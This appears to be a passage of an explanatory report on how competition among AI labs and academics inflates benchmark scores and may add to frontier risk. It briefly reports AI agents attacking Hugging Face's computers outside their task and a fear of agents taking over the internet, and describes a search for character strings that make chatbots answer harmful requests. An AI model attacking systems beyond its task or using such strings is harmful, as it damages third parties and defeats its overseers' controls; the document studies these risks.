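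Singh and colleagues saw no academic laboratory testing privately between January and March 2025. They suspect that only some developers knew private testing was possible. Universities may also have had fewer versions to test, so the finding isn't evidence that academics are more scrupulous.

In the third case, nobody hid anything from the organisers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. A program called a harness relays the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features the developer designed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

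| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI quoted the 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and said that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Many people compared that figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and admits that its own coverage had made the same comparison. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

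Comparing scores from different harnesses is much like neglecting the baseline, because the new model gets help that the old one didn't. But OpenAI had a serious argument for the more generous test. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise its history, as it does in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and the other as a test of what a model can do with its developer's tools. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

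Baidu's team broke a rule, Meta used an opportunity the operators allowed, and OpenAI advertised the higher of two published scores. Academics do similar things, but this doesn't prove that companies do them for the same reasons. A student who reports the best of ten runs and a company that publishes the best of 27 models both gain from luck, whatever their motives.

None of these companies made a system more dangerous by inflating its score. A company that exaggerates its results may still test carefully for safety, and one that reports them accurately may not.

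### What people in the companies say they want

In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian describes a conversation at a conference between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who was then working at Google. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the atomic bomb "technically sweet".

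Hinton's remark is good evidence that a researcher may continue with work he thinks is dangerous for reasons other than money. It is weaker evidence about status. Someone who wants recognition would mind reading the answer in another person's paper much more than someone who is merely curious. Someone who wants to make the discovery personally is in between, since that usually means making it first. Hinton also thought that human-level AI would not arrive before 2070, so he had little reason to think he was in a race for it.

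More recent statements mostly give other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes that he works on AI because it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He asks the industry to slow down and warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees about the incentives and describes the companies as racing for market share and investors' cash. He adds that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

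In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes companies competing over reputation. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, companies that want to be admired may take more care. But they want recruits partly because good researchers help them make money, so they aren't competing for status alone. The account also comes from someone who benefits if people think Anthropic is responsible.

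Public statements are a poor measure of ambition, because few executives would admit to risking a disaster for fame, and they may not know their own motives. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) discusses Amodei's proposal partly in terms of self-deception. Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades, also says that Elon Musk responded to early warnings about AI by trying to build it himself and control as much of it as he could. On Goertzel's interpretation, which is not Musk's own explanation, Musk wanted power rather than profit or recognition.

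### When the prize is a powerful AI

Structural biologists who come second still get 79% of the winner's citations, but nobody knows what second place in AI will be worth. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Donald Trump has said "whoever wins AI, wins", and that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If second place were worth nothing, the two-lab condition would make rushing worthwhile whenever the loss from rushing was less than 50% of the value of winning, compared with 10.5% for the structural biologists.

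That belief may be wrong. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how having a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Leads have also been short. Singh and colleagues note that Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it the next day. Some people also gain by exaggerating the prize. Mint's *What's wrong with calling it an 'AI race'?* observes that a company raising money benefits if investors believe the first to build general AI will have a permanent monopoly. The biologists overestimated what they would lose by coming second, and AI companies and governments might do the same.

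A rushed paper and a rushed AI system both do much of their harm to people outside the race. The bird student's mistake wastes her readers' time, and an AI company's mistake could do far more damage. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by skipping some safety tests, which adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, which is more than the company gains. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it still expects to gain $10 billion overall by skipping the tests.

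In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

The comparison with the student fails if an accident could kill everyone. A researcher who publishes a false result may even get promoted, while the head of an AI company would die with everybody else. This should make AI companies more careful than academics, but it may not if their leaders think the danger is small or that a rival will take the same risk anyway. The leaders' ages could also matter. In *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, Mironov (2026) imagines a choice between getting powerful AI in 3 years with a 20% chance that it kills everyone, and waiting 15 years to reduce that chance to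 5%. Either way, there is also some chance that it cures ageing. A selfish 30-year-old should wait, but a selfish 75-year-old might hurry for a reason unrelated to profit or status, because he may not live another 15 years.

People can usually correct a bad paper, though in metric learning the correction took about four years. Companies can often correct their mistakes too, by withdrawing or repairing a model. The academic case is a reasonable guide to correctable failures like these. We can learn little from it about a failure that nobody survives or can reverse, because no benchmark paper has ever caused one.

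Companies are also freer than academics to keep their methods secret. Publishing everything would let outsiders look for dangers, but it would also help rivals build the same system. This secrecy makes an agreement to slow down harder to enforce. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. To solve this, Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

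The race to build powerful AI is also harder to leave. If the bird student gives up on leaderboards, other people's inflated scores can't do her much harm, but a company that stops building AI loses its investors and still faces whatever its rivals build. Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. Musk endorsed the call to slow down but thought that research probably wouldn't slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public instead.

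rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that after agreeing to slow down, the companies released several more models that beat their own previous benchmark scores. This is what one would expect from people who want to slow down but can't do it alone. It is also what one would expect from people who never meant it. The releases don't prove bad faith, since Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting progress.

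### How much of the race is about status?

Governments bring a fear of domination by rivals, a motive that hardly features in the competition for papers. When the heads of several AI companies backed Amodei's proposal, Trump rejected it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* also attacked it as an attempt to protect American dominance. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, rivals take more risks the more they mind losing to each other, and two governments that each fear domination by the other may mind a great deal. But governments can change course. By November, Amodei was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Status is also some of what governments want, and Mint mentions the prestige of matching a superpower's technology.

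With three motives, the two-lab condition for rushing becomes

$$\frac{G_s + G_m + G_p}{2} > c$$

where *G*ₚ is the part of the gap between first and second place that comes from the pursuit of state power. Suppose status, money and state power are each worth 3 points, so that each supplies a third of the motive. What happens when some of them disappear depends on *c*, the cost of rushing.

| Cost of rushing | All three motives | Without the money | With status alone |
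|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | Race |
| 2 | Race | Race | No race |
| 4 | Race | No race | No race |

Status makes up the same share of the motive in every row, but it can sustain the race alone only in the first row. Removing the money ends the race only in the last row. Predicting the effect of public ownership therefore requires knowing how large the downside of rushing is, even when status's exact share of the motive is known.

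The academic evidence comes from people who risk little by rushing. A student who neglects the baseline risks some embarrassment, and probably nobody will notice. A company that skips a safety test may risk lawsuits, its reputation or much worse, so a desire for recognition that can spoil a paper might not be strong enough to make a company skip the test. But the first person to build a machine that can outthink humanity would be far more famous than anyone who has topped a leaderboard.

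## How much academic racing adds to frontier risk

University researchers have little chance of becoming famous for building one of the most capable AI systems, because almost no university can afford to train one. "Frontier risk" is the risk of severe harm from these systems. If universities can't build them, even careless competition among their researchers to publish papers may add little to that risk.

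### Eight chips for a hundred days

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the computers they could use. Most could use between one and eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, for days at a time, and the better equipped could use them for weeks. Some 85% had no budget for renting computers from a cloud company, and only 10% had access to Nvidia's H100, then its newest chip for data centres. One respondent said the wait for chips was much longer before conference deadlines.

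Suppose the student with the bird photographs gets eight H100s to herself for 100 days, which is more than most of these researchers had. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If her program reaches 40% of that, the 8.64 million seconds give her

$$8 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64\times 10^{6} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025, the largest training run it knows of. That is 18,000 times as many, and the student would need about 4,900 years to catch up. In chip-hours the gap is nearer 13,000, because Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours implies that xAI got more than 40% out of each chip. It puts the cost at $490 million.

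Very few leading models now come from universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and five were collaborations between the two. People pick the models by hand, partly for their state-of-the-art results, so the list doesn't cover every model released that year.

Companies also have far more computing power for experiments than academic labs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and roughly half of its computing that year went to research and training. If OpenAI divided that half among 5,000 researchers, each would have the equivalent of about 170 H100s. The gap is also growing. Epoch AI finds that computing power has increased 1.8-fold a year in public clusters and 2.7-fold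 a year in private ones.

A country's universities can get closer to frontier training compute by sharing hardware. A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that Swiss universities would soon share a large pool of H100s, which turned out to be 10,000 GPUs. If all of them were used for a single training run, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fourteenth of the Grok 4 run.

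The United States has public programmes too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a pilot national AI resource supported about 900 teams in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million, about 7% of what Grok 4 cost to train, for a centre to run the pilot's permanent successor. An older programme has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027.

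Companies also have a reason to catch careless academic work before it reaches their models. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a large run. If the bird student's component does nothing, a company that tries it will probably find out in a small experiment. But because the experiment will test performance, it may not catch a component that works well but makes the model harder to control.

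### Three university methods that companies adopted

Universities can still influence the most capable systems through ideas that are cheap to discover. Language models work out how each word in a text relates to every other word. For a text of 8,000 words, the results fill a table of 64 million numbers. Standard programs wrote this table to the chip's large but slow main memory and then read it back. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which splits the table into blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table. The result is mathematically the same, but the model processes long texts faster.

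In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) lists FlashAttention among the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and estimates that the published FlashAttention experiments took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight A100s, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, could do that in about a week.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, changes how developers train a chatbot on people's preferences. People compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers used to train a second model to predict these choices and then train the chatbot to please it. DPO skips the second model and adjusts the chatbot to reduce

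$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(\text{preferred})}{p_0(\text{preferred})} - \log\frac{p(\text{rejected})}{p_0(\text{rejected})}\right]\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer, *p*₀ is that probability before this training, β controls how far the chatbot may move from where it started, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start *p* equals *p*₀, so the bracket is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the penalty falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

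Meta used DPO for Llama 3. A developer can use DPO to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests or to make it more pleasant to talk to, so DPO is hard to class as either safety research or product development.

Latent diffusion came from a group in Munich and Heidelberg, with one author at the company Runway. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. The group's method does this on a compressed version of the image. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known system to use the method, compression reduces the 786,432 numbers in a colour picture to 16,384, so each step takes much less computation. The company Stability AI supplied the computers to train Stable Diffusion in 2022.

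All three methods reduced the resources needed for a task, and other people could confirm this by running the code. Users would have discovered an exaggerated claim about FlashAttention's speed within days. The methods show that academic research affects what companies build, but they are poor evidence that academic racing does.

University methods may also do more for companies that are behind than for the leader. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company may keep its discoveries from spreading, whereas anyone can read a university paper. If the leader already has a similar method in secret, publication only helps its rivals catch up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, so academic research could make the race more dangerous without advancing the frontier.

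### How much progress came from universities?

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and estimated how much computing the original experiments took. He attributes seven of the 36, or 19%, to academia. The last column below compares the computing for each with the bird student's 100 days on eight H100s.

| Academic innovation | Year | Operations | Share of the student's budget |
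|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization, which divides work within a chip | 2014 | Negligible | – |
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into pieces | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.03% |
| AdamW, a training procedure | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.06% |
| RMSNorm, which keeps a network's numbers in range | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.5% |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Context parallelism, which spreads long texts over many chips | 2023 | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 3.5% |
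| Finishing the training on high-quality data | 2024 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 450% |

The student's budget would have covered six of the seven, except that context parallelism needed the power of about 400 H100s at once. Barnett found that half the innovations in the whole catalogue would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. He concludes that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much.

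The 19% is uncertain in both directions. Companies tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the innovations used in its own model. Without those five, academia's share is 23%. The table also assigns each innovation to a single sector, which hides collaborations. On the other hand, companies may have developed methods they never published. Barnett counts only the experiments in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later full-scale tests, and companies usually pay for the latter. The computing used to develop innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, 36 times the student's budget.

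Counting innovations treats them all as equally important. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each one helped. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced improvements in a small model and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing on their own, and the combined gain was less than tenfold.

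They found most of the missing progress in two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was "Chinchilla scaling", a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data. At the scale of 2023, they estimate the total gain at 3,360-fold, which is roughly the product of three factors:

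$$352 \;(\text{Transformer}) \times 3.7 \;(\text{Chinchilla}) \times 2.6 \;(\text{the rest})$$

Because the factors multiply, comparing their logarithms gives their shares of the progress, which are 72%, 16% and 12%. Barnett's table credits both the Transformer and Chinchilla to industry, so even if universities had invented everything else, they would account for only 12% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. Crediting universities with the whole unexplained gap between 3,360 and 22,000 as well would raise their share to 28%.

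The true academic share could be higher than these figures, because they measure only the operations needed for a language model's initial training. They therefore exclude FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the operations; DPO, which developers use after initial training; and latent diffusion, which is for images. The Transformer also built on earlier academic work, including a 2014 paper from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal that introduced attention for translation. If universities get even a quarter of the credit for the Transformer, their share of the explained gain rises from 12% to 30%.

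The 352 is also an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and projected the results to far larger ones. They based their LSTM on the one Melis and colleagues had carefully tuned, but warn that more tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's results, so the most important number in the study may depend on an undertuned baseline. The earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had judged such scale-dependent gains negligible.

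*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building large models. If computing had stayed scarce, they might have found more algorithms that suit small models, and universities might have played a bigger part. Gundlach and colleagues raise a related problem for universities today. An innovation that will transform large models can look modest in small ones, so a laboratory with four GPUs may invent it and then discard it.

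### A university test that became a company goal

Writing a difficult test takes human work rather than much computing power, so a university can set a target for companies with thousands of times its computing power. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago built SWE-bench from 2,294 real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a report of a problem, changes the project's code, and succeeds if the new code passes the tests from the developers' own fix. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 45 of the problems (1.96%).

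In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that people had checked. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark became a standard metric in announcements of frontier models. The best score was 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark.

OpenAI said it stopped because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and because some of the tests rejected correct answers. It had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%. One model has since scored 93.9%, so it must have passed many of the faulty tests, which is much easier for a model that has seen the official solutions.

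These faults matter for safety because OpenAI also tracks programming ability under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what precautions a model needs. Tests that reject correct answers lower a model's score and leaked solutions raise it, so a safety team that sees only the final score can't tell whether it understates or overstates the model's ability.

The evidence doesn't support blaming the faults on a rush to publish. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, and later estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken. Writing automatic tests for realistic programming work seems to be hard for companies as well as academics.

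SWE-bench probably drew effort towards models that can repair whole programs on their own, an ability that also matters for cyberattacks. But OpenAI had published HumanEval, a test of shorter programming tasks, in 2021, and companies were already selling programming assistants. Without SWE-bench, they would probably have built a similar test before long. The academic contribution may have been to draw that effort some months earlier and to let outsiders compare the companies.

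### What researchers take with them

Universities may contribute most to frontier AI by training the people who build it. Most new AI PhDs now join companies. A doctoral student spends about five years learning how to design an experiment, debug a program and decide whether a result is good enough to publish. She learns much of this from her supervisor and older students. If they never tune the baselines they compare their methods against, she may not realise that other researchers do.

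AlexNet shows how much one student project can lead to. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built it with Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and trained it on two graphics cards. The ImageNet leaderboard made their ability obvious, and Google hired all three in 2013. Sutskever helped found OpenAI in 2015. Some of the researchers behind latent diffusion later founded an image-generation company, Black Forest Labs.

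The shortage of computing at universities gives researchers another reason to leave. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) cites a study which found that, among researchers working on large general-purpose models, those with more GPUs tended to do better in publishing and citations. For language research, however, the paper's title indicates that more computing does not ensure higher impact.

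People who worry about academic racing can argue that researchers who learn to skip checks to meet conference deadlines will also skip them before product launches. This habit would matter much more than any single paper, because a researcher may spend thirty years at a company. Its persistence would also fit Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which new labs copied the methods of successful ones.

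But people can also change their habits when they change colleagues. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed chose their language models mainly on the recommendation of people around them, and one estimated that such recommendations accounted for 90% of their use. Choosing a chatbot is a small decision, so peers may have less influence on research habits. If they have as much, a careful company could retrain a careless graduate in a few months, but careful graduates could also pick up bad habits at a careless company.

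Racing may also affect who stays in the field, even if it doesn't change anyone's habits. A student who wants to spend six months checking one result may lose out to applicants with four papers and leave for different work. Companies would then be hiring from a group already selected for working quickly.

### Academic work on safety

Universities also do work that reduces frontier risk. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, wrote a program that searches for strings of odd characters that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. They ran the search on models anyone could download and found that the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots, so the companies learned about a weakness from outside researchers. Academics also criticise the companies' claims, as Singh and colleagues did with Meta's private tests on Chatbot Arena.

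Such work depends on access that the companies control. A September 2026 search in *After the Award* (2026) found ten public schemes that give academic and non-profit researchers access to frontier models or suitable computing power. Frontier laboratories ran six, and a public agency ran one. Researchers who receive an account may still be unable to use it, for instance because they aren't allowed to upload their data. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to check safety claims.

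Safety researchers need to publish as much as other researchers do, so racing could weaken their work in the same ways. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that common methods of scoring attacks on chatbots greatly overstated how well the attacks worked. If a chatbot agrees to explain how to make a weapon but then writes nonsense, an author who counts the failure to refuse as a successful attack gets a higher score.

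Researchers can also report ordinary capability improvements as safety improvements. Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper. They ran many language models on standard tests of ability, combined each model's results into one capability score, and compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks.

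Suppose five models have capability ranks of 1 to 5. On one safety test their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, and on another they are 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings of *n* models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. This gives 0.9 for the first test and 0.3 for the second. A company can expect to move up the first ranking just by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

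A test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. If more capable models really do give fewer false answers, users benefit. But that improvement would have come anyway, so a researcher who wants to reduce risk should work on something that doesn't improve as models become more capable. A student who wants a paper has the opposite incentive, because she can get a top score on the correlated test by switching to a newer model.

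As a remedy, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed in 2022 that researchers add a section to their papers analysing how the work might raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe, including whether it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Both had earlier helped create MMLU, the test whose scores chief executives now quote to shareholders, so they had seen how academic work can become a target.

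The proposal would make authors think about a question that most papers ignore. But authors are bad judges of their own work when acceptance depends on the answer, and overworked reviewers can't easily check a prediction about catastrophes. The section could become decoration, like the unnecessary theorems that Lipton and Steinhardt complained about. A conference would probably do better to ask a few specialists to write the analysis for its most influential papers, since most papers will never affect the frontier.

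### Would more careful research be safer?

So far, most of these effects come from academic research itself and would exist even if nobody in a university rushed. Racing could even reduce them, because careless work can slow AI progress.

Chinchilla scaling is the clearest example, although the work came from companies. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing between model size and data. Later researchers found that the rule was wrong, partly because the experiments were small and left out some of the models' adjustable numbers. DeepMind published the better rule in 2022. On Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, a developer who followed the old rule at the scale of 2023 would have needed 3.7 times the computing for the same result. If Kaplan and colleagues had been right the first time, powerful models might have arrived sooner. (Nothing suggests that they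 were rushing, and an early estimate is often wrong.)

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match pictures with text, is a similar case. Researchers credited its success to the way it compared correct and incorrect pairs. Khandelwal and colleagues say that later, more controlled experiments showed they had exaggerated this effect, and that because these experiments came late, the field stopped exploring other methods too soon. They want universities to run more such experiments to help AI progress. Someone who wants slower progress might prefer that universities keep making these mistakes, but the same carelessness would also harm safety research.

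People who think academic racing adds little to frontier risk can support this with a rough calculation. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing used for leading language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Better algorithms added the equivalent of about 4.3 more, or 38% of the combined progress. If universities supplied 28% of the algorithmic part, they supplied about 11% of all the progress. If racing made universities a tenth more productive, it would account for about 1% of the progress and would have brought the frontier forward by about six weeks over the eleven years.

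The one-tenth share of universities' contribution attributed to racing is an invented number. If the share was half, the figure is seven months, and if racing mostly produced methods that don't work, the figure is below zero. The calculation also assumes that gains from algorithms and computing add together, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

People who think academic racing matters would answer that the calculation leaves out the careless habits researchers bring from universities. Suppose each year of building frontier AI carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, and these habits raise it by a tenth, to 2.2%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident rises from 18.3% to about 20%. That could matter far more than six weeks. But nobody has measured the effect of these habits, and it could be close to nothing if companies retrain their recruits properly.

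On present evidence, academic racing probably adds little to frontier risk through papers, and its effect through people is unknown. Barnett's catalogue stops at two open models from 2024, so better evidence about papers would require companies to reveal which university methods their current models use. To study the habits people bring from academia, a company could compare employees who do the same job but trained in different fields, such as language research, where reviewers expect state-of-the-art comparisons, and privacy research, where they apparently don't. It could count how often each group skipped a required safety check or reported a result that colleagues couldn't reproduce. The company would already have most of the records, but it might not want to publish the results.
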